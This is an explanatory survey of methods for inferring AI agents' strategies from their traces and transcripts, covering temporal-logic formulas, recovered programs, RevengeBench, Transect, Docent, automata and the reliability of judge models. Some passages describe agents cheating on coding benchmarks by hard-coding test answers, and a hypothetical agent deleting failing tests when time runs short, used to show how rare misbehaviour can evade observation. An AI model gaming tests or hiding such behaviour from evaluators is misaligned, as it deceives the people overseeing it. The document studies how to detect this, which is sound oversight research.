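Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, look for such formulas in traces of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each step of a trace is a list of true-or-false features, some describing the agent's circumstances and others its actions. The method first sorts the traces into clusters of similar runs, then searches for formulas that describe each cluster.

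Ordinary temporal logic is too strict for this, because a single exception makes an "always" formula false. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, raises the same problem for language-model agents, whose safety is probabilistic. To allow exceptions, Sequeira and colleagues use soft formulas, which need to hold only for a fraction $r$ of the time. In the example, the agent wrote scripts in two of the three steps before it reproduced the bug. Counting from step 1, "writes scripts until the bug is reproduced" is true if $r$ is 0.6 but false if it is 0.7.

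The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the search uses two templates:

$$F\big(C \wedge X(G_{[0,d];\,r}(A))\big) \qquad\qquad F\big(U_{[1,1000];\,r}(A \wedge \neg G,\; G)\big)$$

The template on the left means that at some point condition $C$ holds and the agent then performs action $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of a period set by $d$. The one on the right means that, from some point on, the agent performs $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of the time until it achieves goal $G$. (In that template, $G$ stands for a goal, not for "always".)

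Many formulas that fit an agent's traces say nothing about its strategy, because they would be true of almost any behaviour. The method therefore compares the agent with one that acts at random in the same environment. If a formula is true of a share $p$ of the agent's traces and a share $q$ of the random agent's, its score is

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

provided that $p$ is at least as large as $q$. Suppose "writes scripts until the bug is reproduced" is true of 90% of the coding agent's runs and 10% of the random agent's. Its score is 1.76. If "changes a file at some point" is true of 100% and 95%, it scores only 0.05.

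Sequeira and colleagues tested the framework on a combat task in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agent had to destroy an enemy command centre, and could first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. They recorded 1,000 runs from each of three agents: an expert program with six known rules, a trained neural network and a random agent. They described the runs with 51 features, such as whether the command centre had defenders and whether friendly ground units were advancing.

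The method clustered the runs by how often and how early each circumstance occurred, and by which actions tended to follow which. The number of clusters, four for the expert and four for the neural network, came from an automatic measure of how well they separated. The researchers then examined the three highest-scoring sets of formulas in each cluster and compared them with the expert's rules and with replays.

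The method worked best on a cluster of 207 expert runs. In these runs, the expert captured a building called a starport, gained aircraft, and used them to destroy the command centre while its ground units stayed still. The formula for attacking with aircraft until the command centre was destroyed held in every run in the cluster and in none of the random agent's runs. This formula matches the expert's rule, which is to attack only with aircraft once it has any.

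The evidence for another rule is much weaker. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the formulas for a cluster of 245 runs recovered the expert's rule for choosing targets based on the relative strength of the two sides. But the formulas that make the target depend on relative strength held in only 2% and 3% of those runs. The researchers had also chosen features partly by looking at the expert's rules, which wouldn't be possible with an unknown agent.

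The neural network's runs formed less distinct clusters of 535, 205, 158 and 2. One formula for the largest cluster links the absence of certain enemy units to an attack on the command centre. It held for 70% of the runs, against 24% for the random agent, but its duration was set to zero, so a single step of attacking at the right moment could satisfy it. The network's units also tended to wander. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that this was indecision, because the method would otherwise have found a tactic that explained it. However, the search could find only tactics that fitted its two templates and 51 features.

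The random agent would also be a poor comparison for a coding agent. Random commands would almost never reproduce a bug, so nearly any formula about reproducing one would score highly. The scores would distinguish the agent from a random one but not from other competent agents. Sequeira and colleagues recognise the related problem that a random agent may never reach the important decisions in a task.

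### Programs

A program can combine conditions, sequences and a memory of past events. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, so an observer may be able to predict it without working out anyone's beliefs or desires. They use a language model to read a trace and write many short Python programs that might have produced it. They then use Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict the observed actions.

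Each program predicts one action at each step. The method gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions, so one wrong prediction lowers a program's weight without ruling it out. Shorter programs have a higher prior.

The table shows this calculation for three programs on the example trace, assuming five possible actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a prior that halves with each extra rule. All three programs run the tests after an edit, submit once the tests pass, and have a rule for when to edit.

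| Program | Rules | Correct predictions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start by editing | 3 | 5 of 8 | Under 0.01% |
| Write scripts until the bug is reproduced, then edit | 4 | 7 of 8 | 5.3% |
| Search once, write scripts until the bug is reproduced, then edit | 5 | 8 of 8 | 94.7% |

An action has a probability of 0.9 under a program that predicts it, and 0.1 / 4 = 0.025 under one that predicts a different action. Predicting the search therefore multiplies a program's weight by 36, which easily outweighs the penalty for an extra rule. But this confidence rests on a single search. If the observer allows for more slips by setting $\epsilon$ to 0.3, the probability of the five-rule program falls to 82%.

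To predict the next action, the method runs the most probable programs and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Jha and colleagues compared it with three alternatives: a network trained to copy actions, a form of inverse planning that uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs, and a language model that predicts the action directly. They report that their method was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives and predicted human players' actions as well as other people did.

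Some of the tests suited the method because the agents were themselves programs. In one simulated world, all ten agents were hand-written to do things such as patrol or collect green blocks. The tests on human players and on a language-model agent in a household simulator are less open to this objection, but in the household simulator the method had to predict only one high-level action near the end of each trace. The method also can't recover a program that its language model never proposes, a limit it shares with methods that choose from a list of candidate goals.

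### Recovering hidden game programs

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder version of this task. A language-model agent observes a hidden program playing a game and must write a single program that acts the same way. The benchmark has 75 hidden programs, 15 for each of five games: BattleSnake, in which players steer snakes around a board; Halite, in which they command pieces spread across a map; poker; RoboCode, a battle between simulated tanks; and RobotRumble, in which each player controls a team of robots.

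Language models had written the programs for earlier tournaments. The researchers selected 40 varied, working programs per game from about 15,000 files and used the 15 strongest as targets. The targets range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

The learner works for five rounds of up to 30 steps each. In each round, it receives recordings of the target playing 20 opponents, along with a list of the states where its latest program chose a different action from the target. It can also design up to five opponents to probe the target, which helped some models more than others.

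The evaluation has the target play new games and compares its action in each state with the action the recovered program would have taken. The average difference is the *action distance*, which ranges from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. In BattleSnake, each move scores 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't. In poker, the distance between folding and any other action is 1, but for a player with 1,000 chips, the distance between raising by 90 and raising by 100 is only 0.015.

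The main result is the share of the starting distance that the learner closes:

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}$$

$D_0$ is the distance of the simple program the learner starts with, and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest distance it achieves in any round. Using the best round matters because later edits often made a program worse. For 16–55% of targets, depending on the model, the final program had a larger distance than an earlier one.

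Rahmani and colleagues tested twelve set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5 closed the most distance, 71.9%, and GPT-oss-120b the least, 33.8%. GPT-5's BattleSnake programs still chose a different move from the target in 15% of states on average. Near-perfect recovery, meaning at least 99% of the distance closed, was rare. The set-up that achieved it most often did so on seven of the 75 targets. Among these targets, stronger players were no harder to recover than weaker ones.

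A simple baseline is to pick five other programs from the pool at random and keep the one closest to the target. Averaged over the five games, this gave a distance of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5. But in RoboCode it gave 0.10, better than three of the four models compared. So a model that starts with a weak program and gets closer to the target hasn't necessarily learned much about that target.

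Revising one program repeatedly also worked better than a version of Jha and colleagues' approach, in which the learner wrote five separate programs after one round of observation and submitted the best. With GPT-5, the average distance was 0.15 for repeated revision and 0.23 for the best of five. Replacing the recordings with written descriptions of the target's behaviour generally lost detail.

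#### Scaffold and effort

The results depend on the harness, or scaffold, and the reasoning effort as well as the model. The main tests used a simple scaffold in which the model could only type commands into a terminal. With GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, switching to OpenAI's Codex scaffold reduced the average distance from 0.15 to 0.12. Raising the effort to high then reduced it to 0.08, and the share of the distance closed reached 83%. The 34–72% range therefore describes what these models recovered with one scaffold, and isn't a limit on what can be recovered from the traces.

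Cost varied even more than accuracy. GPT-5.5 cost about $7–13 per run in the main tests, while Gemma 4 31B closed 51% of the distance for six cents.

#### Reliability

Most set-ups attempted each target only once, but Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target to see how much the scores vary by chance. Consistency in the table is near 1 if the same targets are easy or hard in every run, and near 0 if chance variation hides the differences between targets.

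| Game | Distance closed by Gemma 4 31B (95% interval) | Consistency across its five runs | Consistency across the twelve set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 68.5% (55.5–80.4) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BattleSnake | 66.4% (54.7–78.0) | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| RoboCode | 33.7% (27.9–39.8) | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| RobotRumble | 30.5% (22.3–38.6) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Halite | 63.1% (55.6–69.3) | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In RoboCode, RobotRumble and Halite, a single run is weak evidence of which targets are hard to recover, and small differences between models may be due to chance. The averages for these games are steadier than the scores for individual targets, so we can safely conclude, for example, that Gemma recovered more in Halite than in RobotRumble.

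#### Is imperfect code useful?

A recovered program can be wrong in places and still help someone predict what the agent will do. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by asking five language models to write programs that would beat a target agent. Each model worked from the game's rules alone, the rules and the recovered program, or the target's real code. The test covered four games, excluding poker, and about 81,000 simulated matches.

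On average, every model won more often with the recovered program than with the rules alone, and even more often with the real code. But the test used only the five best-recovered targets in each game, so it doesn't show how useful a typical recovery would be.

The recovered code helped most where a model did badly without it. This pattern may be partly a statistical artefact, because bad luck in the games a model plays with only the rules would lower its baseline and inflate its apparent gain. But other evidence supports the pattern. GPT-5's advantage from seeing the real code shrank over five rounds as it learned from playing, while weaker models kept theirs.

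The hidden programs were also easier subjects than most real agents. They were fixed, had not been written to hide their strategy, and didn't react to being studied. Because they were programs, there was always a program that described them accurately.

### Do readers understand what they get?

RevengeBench's results show that the recovered code had some *fidelity*, meaning it acted like the target. They don't show that a person could understand the code, because its readers were language models. Gimenez-Abalos points out that fidelity and readability often conflict. An agent's complete code would be the most reliable explanation of its behaviour, while the easiest explanation to read might be so simplified that it misleads. The two therefore need separate tests, with fidelity measured by comparing actions and readability by asking people to use the explanation.

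#### Summaries made from examples

One way to avoid errors in translation is to show people the agent's real behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a method Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects a limited number of important states from the agent's runs, where importance means roughly that the choice of action had a large effect on the outcome (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Methods of this kind usually rely on the agent's own estimates of how good each action is, which a trace doesn't normally include.

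*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that HIGHLIGHTS has helped people understand what agents can do, but that it can fail to show how two agents differ. Two agents will often have the same important states, and if they act alike in those states, their summaries will look alike even when one agent is much better overall. For example, summaries of two coding agents might both show the final test run and the submission but leave out that only one of them reproduces bugs first.

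Lage and colleagues found that people generalise from examples in different ways, and also tested whether a summary of an agent's behaviour works better when it matches how its readers generalise. They used two agents, one that chose treatments in a simulation of HIV and one that moved around a grid of coloured squares. For each agent, they made one summary for readers who expect similar actions in similar states, and another for readers who infer the agent's goal and predict actions from it. Each of the 147 participants saw one summary and predicted nine further actions.

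| | Accuracy with the similarity summary | Accuracy with the goal summary | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described looking for similar cases, and the summary designed for that approach clearly worked better. In the grid task, 27% described reasoning about a goal, 15% described looking for similarities, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The summaries did not differ significantly in how well they worked on the grid. The experiment therefore supports matching a summary to how its readers reason, but only in one of its two tasks.

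On the grid, how people reasoned seemed to matter more than which summary they saw. Those who described reasoning about a goal predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who looked for similarities. These groups were small, and people who spotted the goal may have been more likely to mention it. Some participants invented patterns, such as a preference for the centre of the screen, although the researchers had told them that only the colours mattered.

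The examples in these summaries showed exactly what the agents had done, so inaccurate examples can't explain the low scores. Computer models that generalised from each summary in the way it was designed for predicted 67–100% of the same actions, so the summaries contained much more information than people extracted from them.

With several agents, accurate descriptions of each one can still give the wrong idea of how they work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared its own summaries with side-by-side policy graphs, one per agent, that highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. When the agents coordinate, these individual sequences may not form the most likely combination. In a study with 20 people, participants answered questions about coordination better with the paper's summaries.

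#### Formal specifications

Researchers often describe temporal-logic formulas as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications are interpretable, but none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. So Siu, Leahy and Mann ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

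Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification of the plans that the blue team could use. They had to decide whether every plan the specification allowed would win, whether it allowed a losing plan, or whether it allowed no plan at all. Each participant judged 30 cases. The specifications appeared as formulas in signal temporal logic (a temporal logic for quantities that vary over time), as indented English text, or as decision trees.

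Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did not do significantly better with the English text or the decision trees than with the formulas, and simpler specifications were not significantly easier. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly likely to be overconfident.

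Participants tended to accept specifications, which helped when the specification was valid but led them to approve many that allowed the blue team to lose. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets through an agent whose rules permit the harmful action. Participants were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

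Siu and colleagues asked participants to work out in their heads the consequences of every plan that a specification allowed, which is harder than understanding what the specification requires. A recovered program is easier to use, because someone can run it in a situation that worries them and see which action it selects. However, the result is only as reliable as the program's fidelity in that situation, and tests like RevengeBench's measure fidelity only in states that the agent reached.

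## How are strategies read from the transcripts of language-model agents?

The hidden programs in RevengeBench could make only the moves of a known game. A language-model agent can write any command or message, and researchers have no agreed list of the states it can be in, so the observer must first choose a vocabulary for describing its behaviour. Long transcripts and delegation to sub-agents make its strategy even harder to infer.

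A command's name is rarely enough to classify it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, sort coding agents' commands into three main phases: localising the fault, patching the code and validating the patch. An agent may run a script either to find the fault or to check its fix, so the classification also depends on the agent's earlier steps. Running code counts as localising until the agent has edited the project's code, and as validating from then on. Under these rules, the agent in the eight-step trace localises the fault with its search and both scripts, then patches, validates, patches and validates again before submitting.

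This vocabulary has no separate phase for reproducing a bug, so an agent that reproduces bugs first can have the same sequence of phases as one that only searches the code first. The five phases in the study of harness design would distinguish the two.

Some behaviour that looks like strategy is caused by faults in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 transcripts, highlights quality problems such as refusals and faults in tool use. An agent that gives up early, for example, may just have had a broken tool. A transcript is also evidence of what an agent did only if the agent could not alter it.

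### From transcript to report

The UK AI Security Institute's tool, Transect, turns a transcript into a report in stages. The analyst first writes a "Spec" for a family of similar evaluations, which describes the task and defines each kind of activity that the judge models should look for. Pilditch and colleagues suggest asking experts on the task to review these definitions. The analysis then goes as follows:

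1. Transect numbers the turns. Each output from a model is one turn, so the numbers give an order but not the time between outputs.
2. An ordinary program collects facts that the log already contains, such as token use, messages from human operators and the launch of each sub-agent. It also marks each context compaction, where the harness shortens the agent's earlier record to make room for more.
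3. A judge model labels the activity in the main agent's turns. It sees a short digest of each turn, with the names of the tools and up to 300 characters each of the message and any readable reasoning. It must choose a category from the Spec or "none of the above".
4. Transect merges neighbouring turns with the same label into phases. If the judge skips some turns, they inherit an earlier label, and the data tables record that the judge didn't assess them.
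5. A judge model labels each sub-agent, and Transect puts the sub-agents on the same timeline as the phases, token use and operator messages.
6. A judge model writes a headline and a short summary for each phase, using some of the digests.
7. The report links its labels and events to the turns they came from, so a reader can check them against the transcript.

By default, the judge labels a sub-agent according to the sub-agent's instructions. If the main agent asks for a literature survey and the sub-agent debugs instead, the label will still refer to the survey. Even perfect agreement on the labels wouldn't show that the written summaries are accurate, so those need checking too.

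A verifier model can review labels that the judge is uncertain about or that differ across repeated passes, plus a few others as spot checks. It receives the original label before giving its own, so its approval is not an independent check.

### What did the agent do in the research evaluation?

In the machine-learning evaluation described at the start, the main agent was Claude Opus 4.7. Its task, taken from an unpublished paper by human researchers, was to invent a way to detect, without access to the correct answers, when a change in the data would make a certain kind of classifier less accurate. Pilditch and colleagues added custom judges to Transect for this evaluation. A judge model read each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, along with up to three outputs on either side, and each time assigned the output one main research activity.

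The agent spent a long time at the start of the run sorting out permissions and tools, with frequent help from a human operator. The middle alternated between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to disprove the agent's claims. The last part was mostly writing and reviewing the paper.

Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising", which covers proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation. In both, the agent was planning new theory for a detector it had already proposed, and it passed the work to a sub-agent. By comparison, 56 outputs counted as reflecting on progress and 27 as interpreting evidence.

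Token use shows a similar pattern. Self-review and writing accounted for 10.7 million of the 14.5 million "new-work" tokens, which include text the models read as well as text they generated. Engineering unrelated to the research took another 2.2 million, and developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000, or 0.15%. Sub-agents working on citations used about 5 million tokens, mostly while the paper was being drafted and reviewed. This suggests the agent searched the literature mainly to support its paper and less to find new directions.

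The evidence that the agent wrote a lot is much stronger than the evidence that it rarely had ideas. Each output could have only one main label, so a hypothesis inside a message that was mostly about debugging wouldn't count. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, although sub-agents generated most of the text. Pilditch and colleagues add that the agent's scientific reasoning might not appear in the transcript, or that the harness might support writing better than it supports research. They suggest rerunning the evaluation with a changed set-up, for example one that requires the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing.

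Following the sub-agents required another addition to Transect, a program that matched each file an agent opened to the latest earlier change another agent had made to it. The program found 922 links across 131 conversations and tasks, and two-thirds involved the folder that held the paper. In one, a sub-agent opened a review after being told to fix nine problems with the paper's presentation. All five judge passes classified this as responding to an assessment. But opening a file doesn't show that an agent used its contents, and the purpose of 558 links remained unclear.

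### Making an automated analysis open to checking

An analyst can also ask a coding agent to do the whole analysis, from selecting runs to summarising the results. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such an agent may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story. These mistakes don't show in the final answer, and the agent's log is tedious to review.

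Docent, Transluce's tool for studying agent behaviour, lets a coding agent set out its method as an *analysis plan* made up of query steps and reading steps. A query step filters, groups or joins the data, and displays the query and the resulting table. A reading step gives a language model a prompt and some of that data, and returns a summary or a judgement in a fixed format, with citations to the transcript. A person can inspect each reading step and approve it before it runs, or tell the coding agent to skip the approval.

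In Transluce's demonstration, the analyst asked Claude Code to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software problems. Claude Code wrote a query to select 200 successful runs, then had GPT-5.5 score each run from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour. Transluce reports finding cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also used similar AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations.

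The plan makes the scope of the search easy to see. For instance, the query covers only successful runs, so the result can't show how often an agent tried to cheat and failed. But the plan can't show whether GPT-5.5's scores are right. To check them, someone has to read the cited passages.

### Transcripts as graphs and automata

Once each step has a label, the observer can look for structure across many runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a collection of transcripts as an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows showing what can happen next. Its states are simpler than those of the policy graphs described earlier, because each one records only the latest activity.

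For the eight-step trace, the automaton would have six states, one for the start and one for each of the five kinds of action. After a test run, it would allow an edit or a submission, each with a probability of one half, because it doesn't record whether the tests passed. It would also allow a run that never happened, in which the agent writes one script and tests one edit. It would reject a run in which the agent submits straight after an edit, because the agent never did that. With larger collections of traces, the method drops most transitions that occur only once.

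Cho and colleagues built automata with between 7 and 43 states for twelve public datasets, which covered tasks such as fixing software, using websites and serving customers. On five of the datasets, knowing the latest activity reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93, which is roughly like narrowing five equally likely options to two.

The researchers also tried to predict which runs would fail. They gave a classifier features such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred and how unusual its transitions were. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best result was 0.94, on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. On bug-fixing runs the score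 was 0.80, compared with 0.72 using simpler statistics such as run length and the activities in the run. Whether the automaton could replay a run was almost no help in predicting failure, so successful and failed runs must mostly use the same transitions in different proportions.

Early warnings of failure worked less well. After seeing an average of 32% of a bug-fixing run, a simple monitor scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that balances missed failures against false alarms. This was slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored, since 84% of the runs failed. At about the same stage, the automaton's features scored 0.66 on AUROC, which doesn't reward flagging every run.

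#### Does the structure come from the model or the harness?

Cho and colleagues found that one automaton built from four models' customer-service runs could replay the runs of all four. They take this as evidence that the harness and tasks shape the structure more than the model does. But a pooled automaton includes nearly every transition any of the models made, so it could hardly fail this test. The automata built separately for each model are more persuasive evidence, because they had nearly the same states and shared 80–92% of their transitions.

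The models still seem to have differed in how they used that structure. A failure predictor had an average AUROC of 0.88 on runs of the model it was trained on and 0.79 on runs of the other models. Consistent with this, Badertdinov and Golubev could identify agents from how often each one used each kind of command. Comparisons of models in the same harness should therefore cover how often they take each transition as well as which transitions they take.

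A harness's instructions can also give the agent a strategy. Liu and colleagues note that SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and then test it. They analysed 4,000 runs of SWE-agent and another harness, OpenHands, with four models. The agents mostly followed the plan in their instructions, but they also changed course. Successful runs often moved coherently from locating the bug to patching it to validating the patch, while unsuccessful runs were more likely to repeat steps and backtrack.

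This pattern doesn't show that backtracking causes failure, because harder bugs could cause both. Liu and colleagues also tested an intervention in which they built the graph while the agent worked, warned the agent when the graph showed a problem, and sometimes undid its latest steps. Among the problematic cases, this raised the share of bugs fixed by 6.9–23.5%, depending on the model.

#### Learning the vocabulary and the states

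In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that looked for security flaws in 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines. A language model read 20 runs on each machine, proposed its own categories for the actions and their results, merged similar ones and then labelled every step. A learning algorithm turned the labelled runs into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from one state to another.

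Each label includes the result, so a passed test and a failed one would get different labels. The algorithm merges two points in the runs only if what happens after them is similar, so the same label can appear in several states. This lets the chain represent some of the agent's history.

After finding the flaw on one machine, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say this identifies an inefficient habit but doesn't explain it. The probabilities are also rough, because there were only 20 runs. If the 30% came from six of them, a 95% interval would run from about 15% to 52%.

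The researchers then used the chains to help a smaller model attack the same machines. It succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts without help and in 17 of 60 with the best of four ways of passing on the information. So the chains learned from the runs contain something useful, but ATLAS also stores common commands for each type of action, and these may account for part of the improvement.

Repeating the analysis on separate groups of runs can show which transitions are stable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a Markov chain of agents' tool calls from ten simulated worlds together, then one from each world to measure how much the transition probabilities vary. It includes only states that the agents visited at least 20 times.

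### How reliable are judge models?

Many of these analyses depend on labels assigned by a language model. Pilditch and colleagues call judge models with custom rubrics a prominent approach, citing METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hacking incident. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with human labels for the same runs.

In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled the steps of agents using desktop software on 305 tasks, producing 67,264 labels. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The scores below are the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, with 100 for a perfect match. The human column shows the scores of a second person who labelled the steps independently.

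| Question about the step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 | 93.3 |

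The judges were nearly as good as people at identifying what the agent was working on, but much worse at telling whether it could succeed or was making progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last two questions are more subjective, but that can explain only part of the gap, because two people answering them separately still agreed well.

More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol called subgoals impossible 9.7% of the time without reasoning and 5.1% of the time with maximum reasoning, while humans did so 15.3% of the time. An observer who relied on this model's judgments might conclude that an agent was handling a task badly when the task was impossible.

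Other comparisons also find that a judge's reliability depends on what it is asked to assess. They often use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), kappa between judges and people ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across five measures on one set of runs. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 for whether an agent's answer was accurate but only 0.48 for whether its plan for validating an explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

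Kappa is particularly useful for rare labels. In the research evaluation, the judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs "hypothesising". If a second judge never used that label, the two judges would agree 99.7% of the time on whether the agent was hypothesising, but kappa would be 0. Similarly, all five passes agreed on the research-activity label for 82% of outputs, but this overall figure is little evidence of how consistently the two "hypothesising" outputs were labelled.

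Human labels are not always a firm standard either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for made-up values in long transcripts. Their agreement with each other was only 0.40 (Fleiss' kappa), while the judge's agreement with the majority of the experts was 0.71 (Cohen's kappa). The researchers explain that the experts had different thresholds for what counted, and that taking the majority averages these out. This supports using the judge in place of a single expert, but it doesn't show that the majority was right.

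Different judges can also err in opposite directions. *iOSWorld* (2026) rescored 128 runs of a phone-using agent with five alternative judges. One judge mostly erred by failing runs that people had passed, while the other four mostly erred by passing runs that people had failed. An agent's apparent success rate could therefore rise or fall with the choice of judge.

### Choices that can change the result

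Pilditch and colleagues list other choices the analyst makes besides the judge, including the rubric, the statistical method and whether to label single tool calls, reasoning or longer chains of actions. With two reasonable options for each of these four choices, an analyst could produce 16 analyses of the same transcript and report the most striking one.

To limit this freedom, Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the vocabulary before analysing the runs to be compared, and testing it on transcripts that weren't used to develop it. Transect stores the definitions, settings and individual judge answers, so others can see what the analyst chose. By default, it analyses the earliest successful attempt at a task, which would be a poor basis for describing an agent's usual strategy.

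Category names may also influence the model acting as judge. It might label a turn "reflecting" because the agent used that word, even if the turn doesn't meet the definition. Transect can replace the names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions, so the analyst can check whether the labels change. The analyst also needs to repeat the analysis with the original names, because some labels will change between passes anyway. If renaming changes no more labels than repeating does, the judge is probably not relying on the names.

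The 580 outputs in the research evaluation come from a single run, so they show only how one attempt went, and labelling more outputs from that run wouldn't change this. To learn whether Claude Opus 4.7 usually neglects hypotheses, an analyst would need repeated attempts at several research tasks, with expert labels to check the judge.

### The case for behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study AI agents the way behavioural scientists study people and animals, by observing them, changing their surroundings and interpreting what they do. The paper's priorities include inferring policies from chains of actions.

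They start from the fact that different strategies can earn the same score. In their coding example, one agent hard-codes answers to the failing tests and another fixes the underlying fault. Both pass. If $M$ is the score and $\phi$ is a property of the policy that the observer cares about, the score fails to identify the property whenever two policies exist with

$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B)\quad\text{but}\quad\phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B)$$

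A behavioural test adds a measurement $B$, taken from the agents' traces, that must differ whenever the property does:

$$\phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B)\;\Rightarrow\;B(\pi_A)\neq B(\pi_B)$$

For the coding agents, $B$ might include the size of the edit and the complexity of the new code. But the definition doesn't limit false alarms, so a measurement that differed between every pair of agents would satisfy it without showing which agents hard-code answers. A useful test must also give similar results for agents that share the property.

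The coding example is also weaker support for reading traces than it appears, because the hard-coded answers are visible in the finished code, as Cherep and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier robotics research provides a stronger example. A controller that could use only full power or none scored as well as conventional controllers on standard simulated tasks, but controlling a real machine that way could damage it. This problem was visible in the sequence of actions but not in the score.

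Cherep and colleagues argue that results are not all that matters, because knowing how an agent succeeds is often the best guide to what it will do when conditions change. They also recommend probing agents by deliberately changing the conditions. When they altered web page details such as prices and ratings, they found that shopping agents were far more sensitive to the changes than human shoppers were.

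Cherep and colleagues don't want behavioural tests to replace performance benchmarks, which work well when the score captures what matters. They describe human reading of traces as slow, subjective and hard to scale, but concede that automated methods may not yet be reliable. The OSWorld-Pro results support that doubt about automated methods, especially for judging whether an agent could have succeeded. Cherep and colleagues also accept that studying a model's internals can support stronger claims about what causes its behaviour, but they think such findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of how an agent acts.

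## When do different policies leave the same trace?

Two agents that work differently can leave the same trace. A policy, goal or reward is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough of that data would distinguish it from the alternatives. Identification can fail in three ways. Two policies may differ only in situations the trace doesn't include. The same policy may be optimal under different rewards. Finally, an observer who knows the whole policy still can't infer the agent's goal without assuming something about how well the agent plans.

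### Situations the trace never reaches

Suppose two coding agents behave identically, except that one deletes any test that still fails when it is about to run out of time. Until that situation comes up, both policies give every observed action the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the observations don't change an observer's beliefs about which policy the agent follows. If the situation comes up in one run in 1,000, an observer who reads 500 runs of the agent that deletes tests has a 61% chance of never seeing a deletion. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. If the test harness never imposes a time limit, the observer won't see a deletion in any number of runs.

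RevengeBench's test of recovered game programs has the same limit. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare states, or states that an adversary provokes, may matter far out of proportion to their share of the record. They describe a recovered program as one of a class of programs that fit the behaviour about equally well.

### Different rewards, same policy

Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy in every state and wants to find its reward function. In the extreme case, which Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000, the reward is the same everywhere and every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. The maximum-entropy method described earlier avoids this answer, because an agent with a constant reward would act at random, and most agents don't. But other ambiguities remain. For example, doubling every reward leaves the agent's order of preference unchanged.

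Rewards for intermediate steps are a less obvious case. The two invented reward functions below are for a coding agent that must reproduce a bug before it can fix it.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0 | 3 |
| Submit a fix afterwards | 10 | 7 |
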